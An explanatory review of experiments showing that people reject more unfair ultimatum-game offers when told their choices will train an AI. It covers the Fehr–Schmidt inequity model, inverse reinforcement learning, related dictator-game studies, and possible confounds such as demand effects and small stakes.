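# How people change their choices when told those choices will train an AI

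## The ultimatum game and how an AI learns from people's choices

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Treiman, Ho and Kool found that people playing a game about dividing money reject more unfair offers, at a cost to themselves, when told that an AI will learn from their choices. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), they reported a longer series of experiments in which people who returned for another session kept rejecting such offers, even though they knew their choices would no longer train an AI.

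The finding matters outside the laboratory because many AI systems learn to predict, imitate or serve people from behavioural training data, which are records of people's choices. If people choose differently when they know their choices will train an AI, the system's builders will draw wrong conclusions from those records. The experiments behind this finding used the ultimatum game, one of the simplest bargaining games in economics.

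### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, two players have a sum of money to divide, say $10. The proposer offers a split, with no bargaining or second offer. The responder either accepts it, and both take their shares, or rejects it, and both get nothing. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced the game in 1982.

A responder who cares only about her own money accepts any positive offer, because even $1 is better than nothing. A proposer who is just as selfish and expects this offers the smallest sum the rules allow. Economists call this reasoning backward induction because it starts from the last move and works back to the first.

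Real proposers and responders both depart from the prediction. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of the offers. In the individual studies the paper cites, the mean offer varied by place, from 26% among 21 participants in Peru to 51% among 11 participants in Japan.

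The 16% figure understates how often responders reject low offers, because proposers seldom make them. In industrial societies the most common offer is half, according to Henrich (2000), and responders there usually accept an average offer but often reject one below 20%. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that a majority of recipients refuse offers of 20% or less. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, put the threshold for rejection a little higher, at 20–25%, and Treiman and colleagues give 30% as an example. On a $10 split, then, responders often refuse $1 or $2, disagree about $3, and mostly accept $4 or $5. The main AI-training experiments count $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair, which fits this pattern reasonably well.

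The amount of money at stake also affects people's choices. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tests language models on both games and uses a study by Andersen and colleagues in Northeast India as its human benchmark. In that study, 916 participants played for sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages, and responders became less likely to reject low offers as the sums grew. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found fewer rejections when there was more money to divide. Experiments with small sums therefore measure people's preference for fairness when acting on it costs them the least.

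Practice also changes how responders play. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from seven papers on repeated play and found that experienced responders accept high offers more often and reject low ones more often. Someone who plays many rounds may therefore reject low offers more often even without being told about AI training. To support a claim about the effect of AI training, a study needs a control group that plays the same number of rounds.

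### Why people refuse money

Researchers often describe rejection as altruistic punishment, in which the responder gives up money to punish an unfair proposer and the proposer's next partner benefits. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues tested this with 16 adults who had donated a kidney to a stranger and 28 matched controls. Each responded to 24 offers of 45%, 30% or 20% of the stake. If altruism drives rejection, the donors should have rejected more unfair offers than the controls, but they did not. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about everyday courtesies, such as holding doors open, were more likely to reject the 30% offers, and donors and controls had similar scores. The researchers took this as a sign that people reject unfair offers partly out of regard for social norms. With only 44 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups,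 so it weakens the altruistic explanation but does not rule it out.

Anger is the other common explanation, and there is good evidence for it. In what economists call private impunity games, rejecting an offer neither harms the proposer nor teaches anyone anything, but Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues point out that people usually still reject unfair offers. They also cite evidence that people punish more when punishment can deter later unfairness. A responder who believes that an AI proposer is learning from her has a reason to refuse that she would lack in an ordinary one-off game, because her refusal might change what the AI offers her or somebody else next time.

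### The dictator game

Economists used the dictator game, in which one player decides the split and the other has no say, to find out why proposers in the ultimatum game are so generous. Polachek and colleagues note that proposers typically offer more than dictators give, which suggests that proposers are generous partly because they fear rejection.

In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the division and so has no way to punish an unfair partner. The dictator has received no offer that she could resent, so her decision shows how she wants the money divided. This makes the game a useful check on the AI-training result. If people also divide money differently as dictators when they believe an AI is learning from them, anger at a stingy proposer cannot be the cause.

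### A formula for the dislike of being behind

The most widely used model of these choices comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999. It assumes that people care about their own money and also dislike a gap between their share and the other player's. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, give the two-player version, in which a player who receives x while the other receives y values the outcome at

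x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here α (alpha) measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β (beta) measures how much they dislike being ahead. At most one penalty applies at a time, since a player can't be both behind and ahead.

Now take a responder who gets an offer of s dollars out of 10, with s below 5. If she accepts, she has s and the proposer has 10 − s, so she is behind by (10 − s) − s, which is 10 − 2s. The β term drops out. Accepting is therefore worth

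s − α(10 − 2s)

If she rejects an offer, both players get nothing, so there is no gap between them and the formula gives 0. She therefore accepts when accepting is worth more than 0 and rejects when it is worth less. For example, an offer of $2 is worth 2 − 6α to her, so she rejects it if α is greater than one third.

A responder with an α near zero hardly minds the gap and accepts almost any offer. The higher her α, the closer an offer must be to an even split before she accepts it, and with a high α she will give up money to avoid the gap. She accepts $5 however high her α is, because an even split leaves no gap. The model also allows a negative α, which describes someone who is glad when the other player gets more.

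If a dictator keeps at least half, her choice depends only on β. The model predicts that she keeps everything if β is below 0.5 and splits equally if it is above. Many real dictators give something in between, which the model cannot reproduce because its formula is piecewise linear. Even so, we can learn about β from a dictator's gifts and about α from a responder's refusals.

Fehr and Schmidt chose their values of α to fit earlier ultimatum results. They gave 30% of people an α of 0, 30% an α of 0.5, 30% an α of 1, and 10% an α of 4. Nunnari and Pozzi later collected 145 estimates of α, averaging 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The estimates varied widely, and about 40% of the raw ones were zero or negative. They were also higher when they came from strategic games than from tasks in which one person decides alone. So α summarises how someone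 chose in a particular setting and should not be treated as a fixed trait.

The formula counts only the two players' payoffs. It has no term for returning kindness or unkindness, although Cooper and Dutcher found that models with such reciprocity fitted their data best. It also has no term for teaching, so someone who refuses $3 because she hopes to influence an AI looks the same as someone who refuses it because she hates getting less than the other player.

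### Two ways to learn from the choices

Suppose an AI developer has a record of several hundred people's answers to offers between $1 and $6. The most direct way to use it is to train a system to imitate them. The system learns how often people accepted each amount and accepts at the same rate, so if they took $3 six times in ten, it does too. It doesn't need a theory of why they did so. An AI proposer can use the same predictions to offer just enough to avoid a refusal. But pure imitation is little help in situations unlike those on record. For example, the system can't learn how people would divide money in a dictator game from how they answered offers to split $10.

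Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act to get something they value, and it infers what that is from their actions. Engineers call the result a reward function, a rule that scores situations as better or worse. In the ultimatum game, the reward function could be the Fehr–Schmidt formula with α unknown. The system tries a value of α, works out which offers a person with that α would accept, compares them with the recorded choices, and adjusts α until the two match as closely as possible. Since nobody follows a formula perfectly, practical versions allow for some inconsistency. The system can then use its estimate of α to work out how the person would probably respond to a split that isn't in the record.

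*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to real sharing decisions. In the study, 300 adults in the United States played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs in separate halves of a kitchen make onion soup. One chef has a long walk to the onions. The other can pass onions across, but doing so takes time and therefore loses points. In the first round, participants who identified as Latino shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and those who identified as White shared 0.14. The researchers inferred a reward function from each group's play, and an AI agent that used it showed the altruistic tendency of that group's average player, including in a new task. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and it rests on group averages in one small game.

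The same experiment shows why inferring values from behaviour is risky. In the second round, the participants swapped roles with their partners and played the disadvantaged chef. Those whose partner helped them shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while those whose partner did not help shared about as much as before. An AI that watched the helped players only in the third round would infer more generous values than one that watched them only in the first.

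### The assumption behind both methods

Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning usually rest on the assumption that people make the same choices whether or not they are being recorded for training. In the ultimatum game, this means a responder is equally likely to accept an offer of s dollars whether or not she knows that an AI will learn from her answer. Treiman and colleagues write that AI models are often trained on human behaviour under the assumption that the data are unbiased, and argue that their five studies show this assumption is wrong.

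The premise does not require people to be selfish, or even consistent. A responder who always refuses $3 supplies good data if she would also refuse it when not training an AI, and careless mistakes in both directions tend to cancel out over many choices. The problem arises when training the AI causes people to shift their choices in one direction.

Collecting more data will not necessarily correct such a shift. Treiman and colleagues mention a better-known problem with training data, in which gender classifiers trained mostly on lighter-skinned faces did particularly badly on darker-skinned women. Developers can address that problem by adding the missing faces. But if every participant is told that their choices will train an AI, and most become stricter as a result, adding another thousand participants will only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

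Some computer scientists have dropped the assumption. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues designed algorithms for people who will spend money or effort to alter the data about themselves, and others have since studied how that burden falls on different groups. Their models assume that people respond to the algorithm in the way that serves them best. Treiman and colleagues object that people consistently fail to do this, as experiments with the ultimatum game have shown since 1982. To find out what people do, researchers have to let two groups play the same game for the same money and tell only one group that an AI will learn from how they play.

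## Earlier experiments with people who knew a learner was watching, 2016–2022

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, used a simple navigation task to test whether people act differently when they want someone else to learn from watching them. The learner was another person rather than an AI. They give the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who is making dinner works as efficiently as she can while keeping the raw meat away from other food. If she is teaching a beginner, she might make sure he sees her wash her hands thoroughly, so that he learns to be careful with raw meat.

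### Routes that give the goal away

In the first experiment, 60 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, moved through a grid with three possible goals, marked %, & and #. On each round they saw which goal held the reward. The Do group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goals. The Show group earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner who did not know where the reward was did after seeing their moves.

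Every correct route ends at the goal, so a partner who watches to the end can learn the goal from any of them. The Show group still preferred routes that revealed the goal early. To reach &, for example, a participant could go right and then up, or up and then right. For most of the way, going right first looks like a walk to #, in the lower right corner, while going up first rules out # sooner. On the rounds with % or & as the goal, the Show group took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the Do group.

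### A demonstrator who thinks about the observer

Ho and colleagues explain the difference with a model that builds on earlier work about teaching by example. A good example fits the idea the teacher has in mind but fits the alternatives badly. For teaching the idea of an even number, 2, 18 and 202 work better than 2, 2 and 2. Both sets fit the idea, but a beginner who sees the second might conclude that "even number" means the number 2.

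The model applies this to actions in three steps, starting with a person who is just doing the task. She chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the total reward she can expect after that action and λ sets how random her choices are. When λ is close to zero, she almost always takes the best action.

Next comes an observer who assumes he is watching such a person. He sees her route and works backwards to her goal with Bayes' rule. If he thought all the goals equally likely beforehand, the rule is

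P(goal | route) = P(route | goal) ÷ the sum of P(route | g) over every possible goal g

The last step is a demonstrator who anticipates the observer's reasoning. She chooses a route with a probability proportional to

P(goal | route)^k

where k measures how hard she tries to be understood. At k = 0 she picks routes at random, and as k grows she settles on the route that makes the observer most confident of the right answer.

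Suppose a person can reach either of two goals, X and Y, by an outer route or by an inner route that passes close to the other goal. Someone heading for X takes each route to X 45% of the time and strays to Y the other 10%. Someone heading for Y strays to X by the inner route 8% of the time and by the outer route 2% of the time. An observer who sees the outer route to X is then 45/(45 + 2), or 96%, sure that X was the goal, but only 45/(45 + 8), or 85%, sure after seeing the inner route. A person who just wants to reach X has no reason to prefer either route. A demonstrator with k = 1 takes the outer route slightly more often than the inner one, and a demonstrator with k = 10 takes it more than three times as often.

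The model did not predict a difference between the two groups for the # goal, yet the Show group took a swerving path on an average of 0.83 rounds and the Do group on 0.26. Ho and colleagues suggest that participants swerved to signal that they were heading straight for the corner, but they tested for swerving only after noticing it in the plotted paths.

### Teaching which tiles are safe

The second experiment, also with 60 people, gave demonstrators more to convey. White tiles were always safe, and a yellow tile ended the round and paid points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or dangerous, and stepping on a dangerous one cost two points. Participants played all eight possible combinations. Both groups knew which colours were safe. The Show group also knew that another person would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would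 count towards the demonstrator's bonus.

The Do group took efficient routes to the yellow tile. The Show group took detours over safe coloured tiles when they could have stayed on white ones, and stepped back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the Do group. The teaching model fitted the Show group's moves better than a model of ordinary planning, even when Ho and colleagues allowed for more random moves in the planning model, so carelessness does not explain the detours well.

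They then gave both groups' routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task. It still inferred the tiles' true values more accurately from the Show group's routes, so teaching improved the data here. A human observer might learn even more. In a later paper, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something, which gives each pause and repetition a special meaning.

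Ho and colleagues' results don't show that teaching always improves the data. The researchers had decided which tiles were dangerous, so they could check the algorithm's answer, and the demonstrators were trying to convey exactly those facts. In the ultimatum game, researchers have no correct standard of fairness to check the answer against. A responder who refuses $3 to teach an AI may be expressing the standard she lives by, or a stricter one that she would like others to follow.

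Demonstrators also gave up little by teaching in this experiment. Extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, the two groups won about the same number of points, and demonstrators earned more if their partner learned well. A responder who refuses an offer, by contrast, gives up money each time.

### Dictators who trained an algorithm

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) studied choices that did cost money, with a machine as the learner. In July and August 2020 they ran an online experiment with 322 students from Goethe University Frankfurt, half as dictators and half as receivers. Everyone first earned 1,200 points, worth €12, by searching for number sequences in blocks of zeros and ones, so each dictator knew that the receiver had done the same work for the money.

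Each dictator then made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points with the same receiver. One option, which the researchers call selfish, always gave the dictator at least as many points as the other option did. In one pair of options, she could take 980 points and leave 170, or take 760 and leave 490. In another, she got fewer points than the receiver either way and could take 350 and leave 680, or take 310 and leave 1,060. In 18 of the 30 pairs, including these two, the selfish option gave the dictator more and the receiver less. These 18 pairs measure generosity better than the other 12, in which either one player got the same amount both ways or the selfish option was better for both.

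Klockmann and colleagues then used the dictator's 30 choices to train a random forest, an algorithm that builds several decision trees and uses the prediction most of them make. A decision tree is a flowchart that sorts cases by simple rules, such as whether the receiver would get more than a certain amount. The researchers built ten trees for each dictator, each from a random selection of her choices. The trees could use the points each player would get under each option, and the sum and difference of those points. The forest then chose between two new options for the dictator by predicting which one she would prefer. As a check, the researchers later trained forests on 24 of each dictator's choices and tested them on the other six, which they predicted correctly about 82% of the time.

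The researchers based payment on one of the 30 choices, drawn at random, plus the result of the algorithm's decision. The algorithm's one decision therefore affected payment as much as all 30 of the dictator's own choices combined, and each of those choices helped train the algorithm. Participants earned €13.17 on average for about 45 minutes.

All the dictators knew from the start that their choices would train an algorithm. The researchers divided them into five groups, which differed in what the algorithm would do and who would bear the consequences:

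- Baseline: the algorithm decided only for the dictator's own pair.
- Externality: the dictator's choices also supplied half of the training data for a decision about a later pair of participants. The result for that pair did not affect her own earnings.
- Offspring: the dictator also received half of what the later dictator got from the algorithm, and her receiver got half of what the later receiver got.
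- Offspring Switch: the same as Offspring, except that there was a 50% chance of a swap, in which case the dictator received half of the later receiver's payoff.
- Switch: there was no later pair, but there was a 50% chance that the dictator and her own receiver would swap what the algorithm gave them.

The table shows how often dictators in each group chose the selfish option across all 30 pairs, the generous option in the 18 conflict pairs, and the more equal option in the 10 pairs where it was the alternative to the selfish one.

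| Group | Dictators | Selfish option, all 30 pairs | Generous option, 18 conflict pairs | More equal option, 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 | 70.3% | 34.0% | 42.4% |
| Externality | 34 | 71.1% | 31.7% | 39.7% |
| Offspring | 30 | 73.0% | 27.0% | 42.3% |
| Offspring Switch | 31 | 58.7% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Switch | 32 | 63.9% | 41.8% | 51.9% |

Dictators who knew that their choices would affect a later pair were no more generous than the Baseline group. The groups were small, though, and the standard errors do not rule out a rise in generosity of up to about 10 percentage points in the conflict pairs. The Offspring group, who could profit a second time from an algorithm that favoured dictators, made the fewest generous choices, but the difference from the Externality group could easily be due to chance.

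Dictators were much more generous when they might end up with the receiver's share of the later payment. In the conflict pairs, the Offspring Switch group chose the generous option 51.6% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the Offspring group. This difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Comparing with the Offspring group gives the largest gap, because that group happened to be the most selfish of the five. But the Offspring Switch group also chose the generous option about 18 percentage points more often than the Baseline group, a difference of roughly three standard errors.

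### Whether the risk of harm explains the result

Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people who know how their training will affect a future generation behave more prosocially only when the algorithm's future choices might harm them too. The experiment could not test whether awareness of training itself changes behavior, because even the Baseline group knew about the algorithm. In a companion experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), dictators chose more selfishly when 99 other people's choices also trained the algorithm. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval state explicitly in that paper that they are not investigating awareness of training.

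The evidence that both the later pair and the personal risk are necessary is weaker. The Switch group, which faced a personal risk but had no later pair, made generous choices 41.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the Baseline group's 34.0%. The Offspring Switch group, which had both, made generous choices about 10 percentage points more often than the Switch group (p = 0.039). After correction for multiple comparisons, that difference was significant only at the 10% level, and only under the most lenient method the researchers used.

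Adding the later pair also did not make dictators favour equality more. In the 10 pairs where the alternative to the selfish option was more equal, the Offspring Switch and Switch groups chose that alternative about equally often. They differed mainly in pairs where the dictator was behind whichever option she chose. A generous choice there gave more to someone who was already ahead, and often increased the total while widening the gap. Klockmann and colleagues describe the effect as a higher share of egalitarian decisions, which fits the comparison with the Offspring group but not with the Switch group.

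Self-interest could produce some of this generosity, because a dictator who may receive the receiver's share has a reason to make it bigger. In the Offspring Switch group, a dictator's expected earnings are 2.25 times the dictator's payoff plus 0.25 times the receiver's, so the receiver's payoff has a tenth of the total weight. A dictator who cared only about her own expected earnings would choose generously in three of the 18 conflict pairs, the ones where she could give the receiver 380 points by giving up 40.

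To compare this incentive with what people did, the researchers fitted a model in which a dictator values a division at

(1 − w) × her own payoff + w × the receiver's payoff

The weight w can differ depending on whether the dictator is ahead or behind. For dictators who were behind, the estimate was −0.04 in the Offspring group and 0.25 in the Offspring Switch group. For those who were ahead, it was 0.34 and 0.51. Klockmann and colleagues calculate that the change in incentives alone would raise w by about 0.1, and conclude that money cannot explain the whole effect. Their standard errors support this conclusion well for dictators who were behind, but for those who were ahead, the rise exceeds 0.1 by only about one standard error, so self-interest might explain all of it.

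The researchers favour an explanation based on the philosopher John Rawls's proposal that people should choose the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will hold in it. On this view, the possibility of a swap led dictators to consider the division from both sides. Another possibility is that anxious dictators exaggerated the chance of a swap and what they would lose by it. The researchers think this is less likely because the dictator was often the one who was behind, so a swap could make her better off. But they did not ask participants what they expected to happen, so they cannot rule it out.

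Dictators in the Offspring Switch group took 13.9 seconds per choice on average, and those in the Offspring group took 9.9, both including a compulsory three-second wait. People might take longer because they are considering the other side or because they are worried about their own payment, and decision times don't show which. The researchers also had not registered this exploratory analysis in advance.

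### Paying to teach fairness with nothing to gain

The Externality group is the closest test of whether people will give up money to make an algorithm fairer to strangers. Its dictators could influence how the algorithm treated a later pair and had nothing to gain from that pair's result, yet they were no more generous than the Baseline group. Taken at face value, this suggests that people will not pay to teach an algorithm fairness unless they have a stake in the outcome.

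But the Baseline dictators also knew they were training an algorithm, and no group divided the same money without any mention of training. The experiment therefore cannot show whether knowing about the training made either group more generous or more selfish than usual, or by how much.

Dictators are also in an unusual position to teach fairness, because they hold all the power and can set a fair example only by giving up some of their own advantage. A responder in the ultimatum game who receives a low offer from someone else can refuse it, which both punishes the proposer and sets an example. People who will not give up an advantage to teach an algorithm fairness might still refuse a low offer to keep the algorithm from learning that such offers are acceptable. Klockmann and colleagues suggested bargaining games as a next step.

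Ho and colleagues compared people who were teaching with people who were not, but their demonstrators earned money by teaching well. Neither study tested whether people would give up money they could not recover to teach a machine fairness, compared with a control group that made the same choices without being told about any training.

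## The 2023 ultimatum experiments: people rejected more unfair offers

Treiman and colleagues ran that comparison in two online experiments, published in November 2023. In the first, people who trained an AI expected to play against it later, so they could hope to win back the money they gave up. The second added a group who trained an AI that only other people would face. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their plans beforehand.

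### A round of the game

Participants always played the responder. Each round began with a cross on the screen for three quarters of a second. For the next two seconds, an icon showed whether the proposer was an AI or a person from a separate experiment. The offer then appeared as a line of text, such as "I get $6 and you get $4". After two more seconds, the words "accept" and "reject" appeared, and the participant pressed a key to choose, with no time limit.

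Each participant played 24 rounds, 12 with each kind of proposer, and responded to offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers randomised the amounts and balanced them across both kinds of proposer. If each amount came up equally often, each participant saw 12 unfair offers and 12 fair ones.

In the AI training condition, a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI" appeared next to the proposer's icon, and a webcam icon stayed in the corner of the screen while the participant read the offer. The control group saw no webcam and no mention of training. Practice also makes responders stricter, but it cannot explain a difference between the groups because both played the same number of rounds. Merely thinking about AI cannot explain a difference either, because the control group also faced an AI in half the rounds.

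At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid each participant a bonus of 5% of what they had earned in it. Someone who had accepted $3 in that round got 15 cents, and someone who had refused it got no bonus. Everyone also received base pay of $8.50 an hour for a task that took about six minutes.

### Training an AI to face later

For the first experiment, Treiman and colleagues recruited 217 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research studies. They excluded four who had reloaded the page and been switched to the other condition, which left 110 in the AI training group and 103 in the control group. They told both groups about a follow-up session in the next few weeks, with a bonus of 15% instead of 5%. Only the training group learned that their choices would train an AI and that they would face this AI in the follow-up session.

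The training group accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group (p = 0.01), but the two groups accepted fair offers at about the same rate (p = 0.58). Training changed responses to unfair offers more than responses to fair ones (p = 0.003). The researchers tested this difference directly because a significant result next to a non-significant one does not show that the two effects differ.

The evidence is weaker when all the offers are combined. The training group's average acceptance rate was lower (p = 0.04), but in a model of each separate choice, the difference fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.064). If training changes only how people answer low offers, we should expect a weak overall result, because the unchanged answers to high offers dilute the effect.

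Participants may have rejected unfair offers only to earn more later. Kool told TRIADS, the data science institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the work, that the result was "not super surprising", since many studies show that people accept small losses now for benefits later. A responder who expects to face the same AI again for a bonus three times as large has a selfish reason to teach it that low offers get rejected.

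### Training an AI for other people

The second experiment removed that reason for some participants. Treiman and colleagues recruited 339 people and dropped three, again because they had reloaded the page. They report 127 participants who trained an AI for themselves, 107 who trained one for others and 101 controls. These groups total 335, although 336 people should have remained after the exclusions. The first group got the same instructions as the trainers in the first experiment. The researchers told the second group that they would never encounter the AI trained on their choices, but other participants would.

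Both training groups accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001 for each). The researchers found no significant difference between people who trained for themselves and those who trained for others (p = 0.69). The overall drop in acceptance had been doubtful in the first experiment but was clear in every analysis of the second.

This time the training groups also accepted fewer fair offers than the control group (p < 0.001 for people training for themselves and p = 0.04 for people training for others). Treiman and colleagues attribute this to the $4 offers, which the control group accepted more often than either training group. The groups did not differ in how often they accepted $5 and $6. In the first experiment, the training and control groups had accepted $4 equally often.

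An offer of $4 counts as fair in these experiments, but it still gives the proposer $2 more than the responder, so people who want an AI to learn to split money equally have a reason to refuse it. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, α measures how much a responder dislikes getting less than the proposer. She refuses $3 if her α is above 0.75, but refuses $4 only if it is above 2, so her dislike looks much stronger if she refuses $4. The pattern also counts against the idea that trainers were just annoyed at having their choices recorded and refused more of everything, since that should have lowered acceptance of $5 and $6 too. It does not rule this out, because even an annoyed person may not turn down half the money.

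### How large the change was

Treiman and colleagues plotted the acceptance rates in graphs without printing the percentages in the text, but they did give the results of their t-tests. A t-test divides the difference between two groups by its standard error. From the t-value and the group sizes n₁ and n₂, we can estimate the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual participants vary:

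d ≈ t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For unfair offers in the first experiment, t was 2.62, so Cohen's d is about 2.62 × √(1/110 + 1/103), or 0.36. The table gives the same calculation for each comparison.

| Comparison | Drop in acceptance of unfair offers | Drop in acceptance of fair offers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: training against control | 0.36 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Second experiment: training for self against control | 0.62 | 0.47 |
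| Second experiment: training for others against control | 0.69 | 0.29 |

If acceptance rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen trainer would be stricter than a randomly chosen control participant about 60% of the time in the first experiment and about 68% in the second, compared with 50% if training had no effect. Many trainers therefore answered much as they would have anyway.

The effect on unfair offers looks nearly twice as large in the second experiment, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.14, so the increase could be chance. The second experiment successfully replicated the effect, but its two training groups are not independent replications because they share a control group. If the 101 people in that control group happened to be unusually lenient, both training groups would look stricter than they were, on both unfair offers and $4 offers.

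Sampling error also limits what we can conclude from the similarity between the training groups. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 standard deviations more refusals in the group training for themselves to about 0.3 more in the group training for others. The prospect of personal gain could therefore have added to the effect, though probably no more than about a third of it.

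### What it cost to refuse

Suppose a participant refuses every unfair offer. The chance that the researchers draw one of those rounds is one half, the average unfair offer is $2, and the bonus is 5%. She gives up

½ × $2 × 0.05 = $0.05

or 5 cents in expectation. If she accepted everything, she would expect a bonus of 17.5 cents on top of about 85 cents in base pay. Refusing all the unfair offers costs her more than a quarter of her bonus, but only about 5% of her total pay.

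The training itself cost her less than that, because control participants refuse some unfair offers too. If training leads someone to refuse two more $2 offers, for example, the expected loss is 2/24 of 10 cents, or about 0.8 cents. Treiman and colleagues accurately describe the participants as sacrificing their bonuses, but the sacrifices were tiny.

In the follow-up session, the bonus was 15% of one round. To recover 5 cents, a participant needs the AI's average offer to rise by

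$0.05 ÷ 0.15 = $0.33

This assumes that she faces that AI in every later round and accepts every offer. If she faced it in half the rounds, its average offer would have to rise by 67 cents. But someone who refused just two more $2 offers because of the training would need the average offer to rise by only about 6 cents, or 11 cents if she faced the AI in half the rounds. A selfish participant could easily think those two refusals worthwhile.

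She would also have to believe that her own choices affect what the AI offers her. If the AI learned from all 110 trainers in the first experiment, each person would supply less than 1% of the data. A selfish participant would then do better to accept every offer and let the others teach the AI. The researchers did not tell participants how the AI would learn, so some may have imagined an AI trained only on their own choices.

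People who trained an AI for others could not recover their money this way, yet they refused at least as many unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people are "intrinsically motivated to make AI fair". They also suggest that participants may have hoped other people would return the favour by training a fair AI for them. To test this, they propose running the experiment with no later session, so that nobody could benefit from a returned favour. TRIADS describes a further version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI, and the results were much the same.

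### Whether people would refuse larger sums

Both groups played for the same money, so small stakes cannot explain why one group refused more offers than the other. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge, though, that small stakes might explain why the trainers were willing to refuse. They give the maximum reward as 15 cents, which is correct for an unfair offer, but accepting a $6 offer could earn 30 cents.

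In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), the study from Northeast India, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues found that refusals fell as the sums grew, contrary to most earlier evidence. They cite three earlier studies in which responders hardly changed their behaviour as stakes rose, but they doubted that this could hold without limit. Many people would refuse 1% of $10, they write, but how many would refuse 1% of $10 million? They used much larger stakes than earlier researchers and a design that produced many low offers.

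Treiman and colleagues used far smaller stakes than even the smallest in that study. A $10 split was worth 50 cents if the researchers drew that round, or about three and a half minutes of the participants' base pay. The stakes in India were worth at least 1.6 hours of local wages.

How higher stakes would affect the gap between trainers and controls depends on what trainers think they gain by refusing an offer. Suppose a trainer values the lesson in each refusal at 10 cents. She will refuse a $1 offer that pays 5 cents, even if she doesn't otherwise care about fairness, but not a $1 offer that pays the full dollar. If trainers think this way, paying the offers in full would remove most of the effect. But if they expect the AI to divide larger sums later too, the lesson's value rises with the offer, and the effect could persist. Neither experiment varied the stakes, so we don't know which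 is right.

### The webcam and the wish to please

The researchers used the webcam picture to remind participants about the training, but it also suggests that somebody is watching, and people who feel watched may try to act as they think they should. Both training groups in the second experiment saw the picture and neither control group did, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of training an AI from that of the picture.

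A feeling of being watched could push a responder either way. She might refuse $2 to look principled, or accept it to look easygoing. An experiment could test this by adding two groups, one that trains an AI without seeing a webcam and one that sees a webcam with a caption such as "Offer recorded for research". If the second group refused as many offers as the trainers, training would not be the cause.

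The training effect could also be a demand effect. Participants who read "Offer used to train AI" in round after round of a game about fairness may have guessed that the researchers hoped to see them teach fairness, and acted accordingly. Each participant saw only one condition, which made the comparison harder to guess, but the trainers didn't need to know about the control group to guess what the researchers wanted. Treiman and colleagues mention that running the study online may have reduced the pressure to please researchers, but they use this to explain why people treated human and AI proposers alike, not to defend the training effect.

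de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, developed a way to put limits on demand effects by creating them deliberately. The researchers tell one group that they expect people to do more of something, and another group that they expect less. If an explicit hint moves people at least as far as their own guesses would, then their natural behaviour lies somewhere between the two groups. A World Bank blog post on the work counts seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, and the games included the ultimatum game. Across 11 tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and de Quidt and colleagues conclude that typical demand effects are probably modest.

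That figure allows a rough check on the 2023 results. In the worst case, the wish to please made trainers stricter by 0.13 standard deviations and controls more lenient by the same amount, which would account for 0.26 standard deviations of the difference. That leaves about 0.10 of the 0.36 in the first experiment, too little to distinguish from zero, and about 0.36 and 0.43 in the second. The control group had no obvious reason to be more lenient, so the real correction is probably smaller. But the average comes from other tasks, and a reminder in every round may influence people more than a single sentence in the instructions.

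To test this directly, researchers could apply the method to this game. They would tell half of each group that they expect people to accept more low offers, and the other half that they expect people to refuse more. They would then compare the trainers who were told people would accept with the controls who were told people would refuse. If the trainers still refused more offers, a demand effect as large as the one these statements produce could not explain the result. Anyone who attributes the result to demand would also have to explain why the change outlasted the training in the 2024 experiments.

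### What participants thought the AI would learn

Treiman and colleagues told the trainers that an AI would learn from their choices, but not how. They point out that it might have learned to maximise its own reward, to minimise the participant's reward or to make fair offers. The AI would learn something different from the same refusal in each case.

If the AI maximises its own reward, refusing $2 is a good way to teach it to offer more, since the AI also gets nothing when an offer is refused. An AI that aims to make fair offers could also learn from the refusal, by treating it as evidence that people consider $2 unfair. But if the AI aims to leave the participant with as little as possible, refusing $2 would teach it to keep making that offer, because the refusal leaves her with nothing.

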